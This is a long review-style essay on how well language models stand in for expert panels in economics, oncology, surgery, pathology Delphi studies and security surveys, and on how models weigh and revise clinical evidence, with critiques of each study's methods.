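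Some of this fall comes from the measure. Suppose 36% of a panel agrees, 34% is uncertain and 30% disagrees. The modal answer is "Agree", but it would become "Uncertain" if a couple of economists changed their minds, so a model that answered "Uncertain" would not have misunderstood the profession by much. A real economist picked at random from the panel would match the modal answer only 36% of the time. The fall does show that models can't identify which of several nearly tied answers is ahead, but it is weak evidence that their economics gets worse on hard questions. Disagreement, uncertainty and the year together explained only about 9% of the variation in the models' error, so other factors account for most of what makes a proposition hard for a model.

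Gürdal and Torul also tested whether the models had memorised the answers. If a model's error jumps on questions published just after its training data ended, it was probably relying on training data about earlier questions. They ran this test on the two models with the longest record after their cutoffs, both now old. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real jump. Claude 3 Haiku's error did not change significantly.

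The result for Gemini suggests some memorisation, and the result for Claude doesn't rule it out, because the test could have missed a modest jump. Questions from just after a cutoff might also be harder. The two models' results differ, so they provide little evidence about the other 13, and published poll results could account for much of the high scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

### Confidence

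Gürdal and Torul stress overconfidence, and Grok 4.1 is a clear example. It reported an average confidence of 84% but matched the modal answer 45% of the time. But 13 of the 15 models had a lower overall calibration error than the economists. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and match rate, computed separately at each level of confidence. It was 0.061 for GPT-5.2, 0.218 for the economists and 0.391 for Grok 4.1.

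Average overconfidence gives a different ranking. The economists' mean confidence was 58% and their match rate was 52%, a gap of 5 points, and every model except GPT-5.2 had a larger gap. The economists still had a high calibration error because the most confident economists matched the modal answer less often than moderately confident ones did. This measure counts an economist who is sure of an unpopular view as badly calibrated, even if the view is correct.

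This makes the comparison rather unfair to the economists, because they reported how sure they were about the economy but were scored on how well their confidence predicted their colleagues' answers. Likewise, a model's low calibration error here means that its confidence tracks how often it agrees with the majority, but isn't evidence that its confidence tracks how often it is right about economics.

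### Inferring a vote from the reasons

Since the models almost never chose "Strongly Agree", Gürdal and Torul looked for stronger opinions in the reasons the models gave. Their method works as follows:

1. For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes five sample justifications, one for each answer from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".
2. Another program turns each justification, and the reasons given by the model under test, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
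3. A formula compares the model's reasons with each of the five samples and converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The inferred vote is the average of the five answers, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by these probabilities.

The formula in step 3 is:

probability of answer k = exp(similarity to sample k / 0.01) / sum of the same expression over all five samples

By this method, the reasons expressed strong agreement 22.3% of the time, although the models had voted that way in only 0.1% of cases. The match with the economists' most common answer also fell sharply, from 64.6% to 37.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, and no model exceeded 38.3%. Gürdal and Torul take this as a sign that models often pick the right answer while reasoning differently from experts.

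A noisy measure would produce the same drop, and there are good reasons to suspect that this measure is noisy. Dividing by 0.01 makes the formula extremely sensitive to small differences in similarity. If a model's reasons have a similarity of 0.80 to the "Agree" sample and 0.81 to the "Strongly Agree" sample, "Strongly Agree" gets 2.7 times the probability of "Agree". Two justifications for the same side of an argument use much the same words, so a difference of 0.01 could easily come from a stray phrase. Averaging adds errors too, because an even split between "Strongly Disagree" and "Strongly Agree" gives an inferred vote of "Uncertain", which neither sample supports.

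The measure could be checked on real economists, since panel members sometimes publish short comments with their votes. One could apply the method to those comments and count how often it recovers the economist's vote. The models' low scores would be interesting if it recovered 90% of the votes, but would mean very little if it recovered only 40%. Without such a check, the drop isn't good evidence that the models reason differently from economists.

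The same doubt applies to the results on schools of thought, which seem to conflict. In their votes, most of the models were slightly more likely to match economists from market-oriented institutions, such as Chicago, than those from Harvard, MIT or Berkeley. In their inferred reasoning, 14 of the 15 leaned towards a simulated Daron Acemoglu of MIT and away from a simulated John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. The models may really vote one way and reason another, but Claude wrote the simulated economists' arguments, and the method used to score them is noisy. The tilts in the direct votes are easier to trust, but small. Thirteen models agreed more often with Nobel laureates than with other panel members on the same question, by at most 3 percentage points, and all 15 matched American economists more often than European ones.

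### Medical panels

Many formal expert panels in medicine vote on questions that trials have not settled. Every two years, specialists at the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference vote on how to treat early breast cancer where the evidence is ambiguous. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 81 questions from the 2025 conference. The models were prompted to act as expert physicians and could search the web. The conference had not yet published its votes, and none of the answers mentioned the conference, so the models were very unlikely to have copied the results.

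The models chose the panel's most common answer 54% to 64% of the time, compared with an average of 29.8% expected from guessing, given the number of options per question. On questions with two options, the models scored 65%, which was too close to the 50% expected from guessing to rule out luck. Their 43% score on questions with five or more options is stronger evidence of knowledge, because guessing would have given 19%.

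As with the economists, agreement depended heavily on how united the experts were. It was below 50% where the panel was divided and between 75% and 100% where it was nearly unanimous. An oncologist on the team then reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models had matched the panel:

- **Worse than the panel (18 questions):** the models had missed or misread evidence. In seven cases, none of them cited NATALEE, a major trial of a drug that slows cell division, although one model applied its results correctly elsewhere.
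- **Defensible (14 questions):** the models had given reasonable weight to different considerations.
- **Perhaps better than the panel (8 questions):** the models had suggested an option that fit the evidence and that the panel had underweighted.

Only one person made these judgments, and he knew how the panel had voted. If his judgments are roughly right, more than half of the disagreements were not clear mistakes by the models, but scoring the models by match rate alone would have counted every disagreement as a failure.

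Pan, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, gave older models 139 questions from the same conference and supplied two treatment guidelines with each question. The match rates were similar, at 63% for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro and 60% for GPT-4o. On average, 62% of specialists chose the most popular option, so the average specialist matched the panel about as often as the models did. In the economics study, by contrast, most models matched their panel more often than the average economist did.

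This doesn't make the models typical specialists, as their repeated answers show. Pan and colleagues asked each question five times in fresh conversations, and DeepSeek-V3 gave its most common answer 86.7% of the time. For the 51 questions where that answer differed from the panel's, the published averages imply that the model repeated itself about 81% of the time, while only about 56% of the specialists backed the panel's choice. Pan and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage for clinical use. It may be one for a reference tool, but a doctor could easily mistake it for a sign that the question is settled.

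The spinal surgery study, *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026), found a simpler bias. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In this one, 77 surgeons decided which details every study of keyhole disc surgery should report. İyigün and colleagues put 166 of the proposed items to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one at a time and without a role prompt.

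The models ranked the items fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 between their ratings and the share of surgeons who endorsed each item. But they endorsed nearly everything, answering "agree" or "strongly agree" 81% to 96% of the time. All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons did. For example, only 30% of the panel endorsed the item on which forceps the surgeon used. Only one item showed the reverse, with at least half of the surgeons endorsing it but not the models.

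When İyigün and colleagues sorted the answers into strong agreement, moderate agreement and no consensus, the models matched the panel's category on 51% to 52% of items. The surgeons had agreed strongly on 82 of the 166 items, so a program that put every item in the strong agreement category would have scored 49%. The models' ranking contained real information about the surgeons' priorities, but the categories kept almost none of it.

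One plausible explanation is that the models saw each item in a fresh conversation and so had little reason to reject it, whereas surgeons reading through a long list could see how much work the items would add for everyone filling in the form. The prompt's wording also mattered. On a sample of 40 items, a prompt that demanded a single digit and told the model not to decline reduced GPT-5.2's share of endorsements from 95% to 65%, but barely changed Claude's.

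### Do simulated experts disagree like real ones?

How well a simulated panel matches the spread of opinion on a real one depends partly on how much the simulated experts disagree. The economics study offers a rough test if we treat its 15 models as a panel. Two models gave the same answer to a proposition 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most contested third of the questions, models agreed 61.0% of the time and economists 31.2%. Models from the same developer agreed only slightly more often than models from different developers (70.8% against 69.2%), so using models from several developers adds little variety.

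However, all 15 models had the same one-line role, and more specific roles can produce more disagreement. When Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 argue as Cochrane and as Emmanuel Saez, a Berkeley economist known for work on inequality, the two sets of inferred votes had a correlation of only 0.14. Some of that disagreement is probably noise from the scoring method. To simulate the two economists faithfully, the model would also have to produce disagreement on the propositions that divide the real Cochrane and Saez, which is harder than producing disagreement in general.

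Simulated people's answers can vary too little even when each person is given a different background. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, built thousands of simulated households and experts, each with personal characteristics, earlier expectations and some economic knowledge, and asked them about inflation and unemployment. The simulation captured some of the important differences between people, but the simulated participants' expectations were still more alike than those of the real participants.

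Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys*. They studied staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. These staff are busy and bound by confidentiality, so researchers have reason to want substitutes. The study used GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models, all fairly old, and ran each ten times in three settings.

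In the first setting, the models imitated six real practitioners, using each person's job, experience, industry and similar details. The practitioners disagreed widely about AI in their work. The models' answers had little in common with theirs, and most similarity scores were zero. Six people are too few to show whether the models misunderstood the profession or just failed to guess the habits of a few individuals. Because the six differed so much, another six practitioners might also have scored poorly as stand-ins for them.

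In the second setting, the models tried to reproduce the percentages from a published survey of 20 practitioners about false alarms. Each model produced almost the same percentages on every run. Whether those percentages were right depended on the measure. One that compares the overall shape of two distributions showed a close match, while one called chi-square divergence showed large errors for most models. It is calculated by adding this up over all the options:

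(model's share − real share)² / real share

Dividing by the real share gives more weight to errors on rare answers. Suppose a model gives an answer 8 percentage points too often. This error adds 0.016 to the score if 40% of practitioners chose that answer, but 0.128, eight times as much, if 5% did. In a survey of 20 people, though, 5% is one person, so a single practitioner choosing differently could change the score a lot, and the large errors may partly reflect the small survey.

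In the third setting, the models estimated the results of a yearly industry survey from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. Their answers matched poorly in every year and did not follow the changes in what practitioners reported. The match was no better for surveys published before a model's training ended than for later ones, so there is no sign that the models had memorised the published results. This setting's result is perhaps the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on a handful of respondents. The models seem to have applied one general picture of a security operations centre to every year.

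Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the simulated answers had reduced variance and homogenised opinions. That fits their observation that the models drifted towards moderate answers and generic best practice whatever the persona, but it fits some of their other results less well. Different models rarely agreed about the six practitioners, whereas a shared opinion would have made them agree more often. In the survey of 20, the models gave rare answers too often, which makes a distribution wider.

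The way the researchers asked may explain some of this. In the second setting, the model had to produce a whole population's answers at once, and it can reproduce the expectation that opinions differ by giving every option a few votes. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes related work in which asking a model to simulate 30 people, or to state the likely distribution, produced more human-like variation than reading the probabilities it assigned to each option. So a model's answers can be too uniform when requested one at a time and too scattered when requested for a whole population, and neither result shows which experts hold the unusual view or why.

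### More consensus than the experts had

A simulated panel can also reach a consensus that the real experts did not. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?*, repeated a study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about how AI would change pathology by 2030. The experts answered most questions with a rating from 1 to 7 and reached consensus on 141 (78%). Consensus meant, roughly, that the middle half of the ratings fell within one point of each other.

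In 2024, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, five times each at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Every combination of model and temperature reached consensus more often than the experts, on between 83% and 100% of the questions. The lowest figure, for GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, reflects missing ratings rather than disagreement, because the model gave no usable ratings on 30 questions and its five runs reached consensus on all of the other 150. Every combination also reached consensus on at least 33 of the 39 questions on which the experts had failed to agree.

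Pantanowitz and colleagues write that the models simulated a Delphi study successfully, but warn that more consensus doesn't mean more validity. The experiment left out the main feature of the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's answers and reconsider their own. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so its consensus was almost guaranteed. That consensus also often differed from the experts'. Even in the best setting, the model's median rating equalled theirs on only 47% of the questions.

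GPT-4o's median rating equalled the experts' on 46.1% of questions at temperature 0 and 46.7% at 0.7, which is practically no improvement. At higher temperatures, the models differed significantly from the experts on fewer questions, but this is weak evidence of closer agreement, because five scattered ratings are less likely to produce a statistically significant difference than five identical ones. The original study was freely available online before the experiment, so it may have been in the models' training data.

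### How many experts is a simulated panel worth?

Asking several experts helps because their mistakes partly cancel out. One pathologist may be too optimistic about AI and another too pessimistic, and the average is usually closer to the truth than either. The mistakes cancel only to the extent that they are independent. If all 24 experts trained under the same optimistic professor, their average will be too optimistic.

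Statisticians can express this as an effective number of experts. Suppose n answers are equally variable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If the variance of one answer is v, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m fully independent answers has a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of 24 experts counts as 24 independent experts if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. If a researcher draws 24 answers from a model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 24 / (1 + 23 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Drawing more answers hardly helps, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

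Repeated draws are correlated, even though each comes from a fresh conversation, because they all come from the same training, with the same gaps and the same optimism about technology. Pantanowitz and colleagues point out that the draws are still independent as samples of what the model tends to say, and a thousand of them would measure that tendency very precisely. But if the model tends to overrate AI's progress in pathology by one point, the average of a thousand draws will also be one point too high. Treating the draws as separate experts therefore produces error bars that are far too small.

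Using different models helps somewhat. In the economics study, the average correlation between two models' votes was 0.653, compared with 0.374 for two economists. By the formula, 15 models would be worth about 1.5 independent judges, and 15 economists about 2.4. Both numbers are probably too low, because the formula is about shared mistakes, and votes are also correlated when everyone correctly sees that a proposition is true. The comparison is more informative than either number, and it shows that the models are less independent than the economists, who are themselves far from independent.

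How large a panel needs to be depends on its purpose. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical overview of silicon sampling, asks whether a poll measures something that exists or forecasts something that hasn't happened yet, and sees nothing wrong with forecasting from a model. Someone forecasting the St. Gallen panel's vote can likewise use whatever predicts it, and one good model may be enough. But if a panel is convened because nobody knows the answer, it needs judges who make different mistakes.

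### How post-training may narrow a model's answers

Training a model only to predict text gives it some incentive to reproduce disagreement. If 60% of the epidemiologists in its training text reject a claim and 40% accept it, the best prediction gives rejection a probability of about 60% and acceptance about 40%. Post-training instead rewards answers that people or grading programs rate highly. If the raters slightly prefer rejection, a model that always rejects the claim earns a higher average rating than one that rejects it 60% of the time.

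Developers usually limit how far this can go by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(rating / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and rejecting the claim earns one point more than accepting it. Training then multiplies the odds of rejection by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises them from 1.5 (60 to 40) to about 11, so the model now rejects the claim 92% of the time. The minority view has fallen from 40% to 8%, although nobody wanted to remove it. The raters may simply have preferred cautious answers, regardless of the epidemiology.

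Several of the findings fit this account. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* that GPT-3.5 gave almost identical answers on every run to some psychology-study questions on which people disagree. Gürdal and Torul suspect that post-training also explains why their models almost never chose "Strongly Agree". But they tested only finished assistants, and they used a temperature of 0, which could also explain the result. At that setting, a model that gave "Agree" a probability of 55% and "Strongly Agree" 45% on every proposition would never choose "Strongly Agree". Separating the two causes would require testing a model on the same propositions before and after post-training, with many runs at a normal temperature.

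## How models revise a judgment when new evidence arrives

A panel's vote records each expert's conclusion, but not how much any single piece of evidence contributed to it. Suppose two doctors both put the chance of pneumonia at 60% after seeing the same chest X-ray. The first was already at 60% and gave the image no weight, while the second raised the estimate from 30% because of it. Only comparing their estimates from before and after the X-ray shows that they disagree about how much it should count.

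Probability theory expresses the weight of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is among patients who have the disease than among those who don't:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The second doctor moved from odds of 0.43 (30 to 70) to odds of 1.5 (60 to 40), which implies a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for the X-ray. The first doctor gave it a ratio of 1, which means it has no bearing on the disease. Experienced doctors have learned how much weight to give many findings, mostly without using numbers. A simulated doctor that reaches the usual diagnosis may not weigh the findings as they do.

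### The script concordance test

Medical educators have used the script concordance test since the late 1990s to probe these weights. A "script" here is a doctor's organised knowledge of an illness and its usual signs. In an example from *Script Concordance Testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two weeks of vertigo that comes and goes. She feels well between episodes. A question about her has three parts:

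1. It proposes a hypothesis, such as a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain.
2. It adds a new fact, such as a history of high blood pressure.
3. The test-taker rates the effect of the fact on the hypothesis, from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

Examiners compare the rating with those of experienced clinicians who took the same test. For an important exam, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend a panel of at least 15. The scoring rule is:

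credit = votes for the chosen rating / votes for the modal rating

Suppose six of ten panelists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. A test-taker gets full credit (6/6) for answering +1, 0.5 (3/6) for +2, 0.17 (1/6) for 0, and nothing for a negative rating. The final score is the average credit over all questions, as a percentage.

Real experts score below 100% under this rule. A randomly chosen member of the panel of ten would earn about 0.77 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave such a test to 155 people in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*. Students averaged 52, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71 and specialists 77.

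*The script concordance test* (Custers, 2018) objects that the method treats the majority view among experts as true. The panellists never have to defend their ratings, so a student who sides with the minority loses credit without learning why, even if the minority had the better argument. Defenders can reply that the test exists for cases where experienced doctors reasonably differ. These cases have no answer key other than a panel, and answers that match the minority view still earn partial credit. Scores also rise with training, which suggests that the test measures something doctors learn.

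The objection is serious when a student's degree depends on the result. It matters less when the aim is to find out whether a model weighs findings as doctors do, because the panel's opinion is then what the model should match. Custers would also allow a similar use in the classroom, as a contest to find the student who thinks most like an experienced clinician.

### Ten models take the test

McCoy and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, put 750 script concordance questions to ten models. The questions came from ten sets covering several specialties and countries. For comparison, the researchers had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores from the published version:

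| Model | Score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | No |
| o1-preview | 58.2% | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% | Yes |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. Their scores were also much lower than their usual scores on multiple-choice medical exams.

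Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps on many hard problems. On this test, however, three of the four reasoning models in the table scored below the older GPT-4o. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models and ranked GPT-4o first, which suggested that reasoning training might hurt performance on this test. Later evidence makes that doubtful, because OpenAI's o3 scored above GPT-4o, although o1-preview, its other reasoning model in the table, scored below it.

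McCoy and colleagues found that the reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that models also treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time. In the vertigo case, one question proposes Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear, and adds that the patient recently had a skin lesion removed. A doctor would probably disregard the lesion, but a model can almost always produce some connection between the two. Its training text may make this more likely, because people who write up cases tend to leave out details that don't matter.

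Fournier and colleagues point out that 0 is also a hard answer for novices, because it takes experience to be confident that a fact has no significance. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) re-analysed three tests and found that 0 was the panel's most common answer on 24% to 29% of questions. A test-taker who never chose 0 would miss full credit on about a quarter of the test.

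### Bad judgment or a habit of strong answers?

Models may lose some marks because of how they use the scale. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, showed that the extreme ratings, −2 and +2, earn less credit on average than those near the middle. In the data they re-analysed, test-takers could have raised their scores greatly by never choosing those ratings, and someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of them.

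That test had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky and colleagues found in 2018 that, on tests with panels of at least 15, answering 0 to every question would score 52 to 53, below the average of real test-takers but well above the 36 to 43 from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1% is about what a person could get on those tests without reading the questions. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a score in the fifties is weak evidence of good reasoning.

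Real panellists used the extremes sparingly, with −2 and +2 making up 18% to 32% of their answers in the three tests. A model that answered +2 on the question with ten panellists would get half credit, even though nine of the ten agreed that the fact made the hypothesis more likely. Researchers could separate errors of direction from errors of strength by merging −2 with −1 and +2 with +1 and scoring everyone again. If the models then scored as well as the attending physicians, their main fault would be exaggerating the effect of new facts. Merging would not help models that treat irrelevant facts as relevant, because 0 would still be a separate answer.

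Custers points out that a fact that seems irrelevant to one disease may make another slightly more or less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the first disease's probability then has to change too. By this logic, 0 is almost never exactly right. Doctors who choose it mean that the effect is too small to bother with. This is a norm of practice, and a model could miss it even with perfect arithmetic.

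No script concordance scores for 2026 models seem to have been published yet. The closest later evidence is a study in JAMA Network Open by Arya Rao and colleagues, which tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* lists Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and two versions of Gemini 3.0 among them. According to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026), the models failed less than 40% of the time when naming the final diagnosis, but more than 80% when listing possible diagnoses at an early stage. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a list can fall short in many more ways than a single diagnosis can. They do suggest that newer models still struggle with incomplete information, although the study measured how models form hypotheses more than how they revise them.

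### Following a patient through a day

In a script concordance question, a model states how much a fact matters, but its own estimates may not change by that amount. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026), Zeng and Zhang measured how much the estimates changed. They used the records of 1,000 intensive-care patients who later went on a ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who did not. A model estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next day, at up to four points in the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care.

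In one experiment, Zeng and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its previous estimate for a patient along with invented new measurements. A strong worsening meant 14 more breaths per minute, oxygen saturation 7 percentage points lower and 4 more litres of supplementary oxygen per minute. A strong improvement meant the same changes in reverse, within physiologically possible limits.

| Size of the change | Average rise in estimated risk after worsening | Average fall after improvement |
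|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

The model nearly always moved in the right direction, and it moved further when the evidence was stronger. But it responded more to bad news than to good news. Some of that imbalance is arithmetic, because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each revision by the room available in its direction. The imbalance then reversed slightly for subtle changes, but for strong changes the model still used 16 percentage points more of the available room when the news was bad than when it was good.

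It is unclear whether this is a fault, because equal changes in a measurement aren't equal amounts of evidence. A fall in oxygen saturation from 95% to 88% is alarming, but a patient at 95% is already nearly normal and can rise by only 5 points. Intensive-care doctors might well respond unequally to the same numbers, and for good reason. Zeng and Zhang did not give doctors the task, so their experiment shows an imbalance in the model but not whether doctors share it.

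In two control conditions, the estimate held steady, as it should. It never changed when the prompt stated that there were no new measurements, and it stayed the same in 97% of cases when the prompt repeated the old ones. These results seem to contradict McCoy's finding about irrelevant details, but the recently removed skin lesion in McCoy's test looks like a clue, while repeated numbers and a statement that nothing is new do not.

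More worryingly, the model's own earlier opinion swayed its new estimate. When Zeng and Zhang left the patient's data unchanged and raised only the previous estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points on average. Some influence is defensible, since a doctor who hears that a colleague was very worried may check again, but here the number came with no reasons and no information about the patient. Warning the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date slightly reduced this influence but made the estimates less accurate overall.

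With real rather than invented measurements, access to the previous assessment increased the average error of all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The models were Qwen3 (8B and 32B), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mistral Small 24B, MedGemma (4B and 27B) and Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-8B, access made 46% of estimates worse and 30% better, and raised estimates by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the assessments were followed by a move to a ventilator within a day, so a general upward shift would do more harm than good even if the model revised sensibly in other ways.

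Zeng and Zhang also tried a filter that let the earlier assessment influence an estimate only when the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. Among the estimates that changed, the share that got worse fell from 60% to 47%, but the filter allowed this influence in less than 6% of cases.

All of these models are small, and Qwen3-8B could barely do the basic task. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it gave the first a higher risk about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment shows how a weak forecaster revises its estimates, and is worth repeating with a model that can tell the patients apart.

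### When the guidelines change

Medical recommendations can change even when the patient's condition does not. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how much stronger models handle such changes in a second study from October 2026, *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 changes to recommendations from successive versions of medical guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and applied the new recommendation in full.

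Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults with a certain disease, and now recommends it only for those over 60 with healthy kidneys. A model's answer of "only for people over 60" reflects the change but omits the requirement for healthy kidneys.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
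| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The other nine models (GPT-5.6 Terra and versions of Qwen3, Mistral, Gemma 3, MedGemma and Llama 3.1) showed the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 for Qwen3-4B. Some gap was bound to appear, because an answer can hardly apply a change in full without recognising it. The size of the gap depends on how strictly the judge interprets "in full".

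Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and also found a large gap, judging that 92% recognised the change but only 52% applied it in full. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were still acceptable advice.

Models seem to adopt a new guideline readily but then drop some of its conditions. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers, and it was much more likely to apply a change incompletely when the new recommendation was long. An instruction to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness by 2.4 points, but barely affected how often the model applied the change in full. Doctors who read a long recommendation once might also drop conditions, but the study did not test any doctors.

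### Better diagnoses than physicians

Other studies have found that models diagnose patients better than physicians do. In one of these studies, Brodeur and colleagues (Science, April 2026) ran six experiments with o1-preview, which had scored only 58% on script concordance in McCoy's study. In one experiment, the model chose the correct next test in 87.5% of cases, and two physicians judged its choice helpful in another 11%.

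The most convincing experiment used real emergency patients. At triage, the first brief assessment on arrival, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of patients, compared with 50% and 55% for two attending physicians who had the same information. By hospital admission, when much more was known, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The other experiments are harder to interpret. The blogger allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that five of the six compared o1-preview with physicians from earlier publications, who had worked on different cases and been graded by different people. The model led by 55 percentage points on one set of cases, Grey Matters, but some of that lead could come from easier cases or more generous grading. The emergency experiment avoids this problem because the model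 and the physicians had the same patients. However, it used only text, so the physicians could not examine anyone, and physical examination is a large part of what they do at triage.

The gap may have shrunk partly because physicians made better use of the later evidence, but it would have shrunk anyway if the full results made most diagnoses obvious. Some gap may also remain even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

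Microsoft's study of its system MAI-DxO (Science, October 2026) gives stronger evidence that models can revise well enough to reach the right diagnosis. The system starts with little information about a simulated patient and has to ask questions and order tests. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) describes an earlier version in which several models debated hypotheses and adjusted them as results came in. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials.

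Those cases are rare and difficult by design, and in practice a generalist would refer many of them to a specialist. But MAI-DxO still led 80% to 47% on more typical emergency cases, so the choice of cases explains only some of its advantage. A system that ignored test results or followed every false lead could not have done this well.

### Right more often, with different weights

These results are compatible with McCoy's, because a correct diagnosis requires only that the model rank the right disease first. Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, with equal probability at first. Three findings have likelihood ratios in favour of A of 3, 2 and 0.5. Their product is 3, so the odds of A are 3 to 1 and its probability is 75%. A model that overreacts by squaring every ratio would get odds of 9 × 4 × 0.25, or 9 to 1, and a probability of 90%. It would still name the right disease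 if the patient has A, despite giving every finding the wrong weight.

The overreaction can change the diagnosis when one disease is much more common than the other. If B is four times as common as A, the same findings should put the probability of A at 43%, but the model estimates 69% and picks A even though B is more likely.

A model can make up for such mistakes in weighing evidence by knowing about more diseases. Suppose a physician thinks of the right disease in 50% of a set of hard cases and settles on it in 90% of those. The physician will be right in 45% of all the cases. A model that thinks of the right disease in 90% of the cases and settles on it in only 80% of those will be right in 72%, even though it is worse at weighing evidence. Broader knowledge may explain some of MAI-DxO's lead on rare diseases, although we can't tell how much from the accuracy figures.

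The weights hardly matter to someone who wants a list of diseases to test for, because the tests will correct any errors. They matter more when a decision depends on the probability itself. If doctors start a risky treatment only above 80%, they would order another test at the 75% in the first example but start treatment at the model's 90%. Weights also matter when a model monitors a patient over time, since a model that overreacts will raise alarms about ordinary fluctuations. Someone who uses a simulated cardiologist to predict how real cardiologists will respond to a new trial needs it to use the profession's weights, even where they are mistaken.

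Likelihoods come from collecting and analysing data, as Custers notes, so more votes won't settle whether a model or a panel is right when they disagree about a finding. For a common finding such as high blood pressure in patients with vertigo, researchers could get the actual ratio from hospital records and measure how far the doctors and the model each are from it.

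## Applying written rules for grading evidence

People who review clinical trials write down their rules for grading evidence in enough detail for someone to check a model's answers against them at each step. With doctors, it is hard to tell where a model's reasoning departs from theirs, because they seldom write down how much weight they give a finding.

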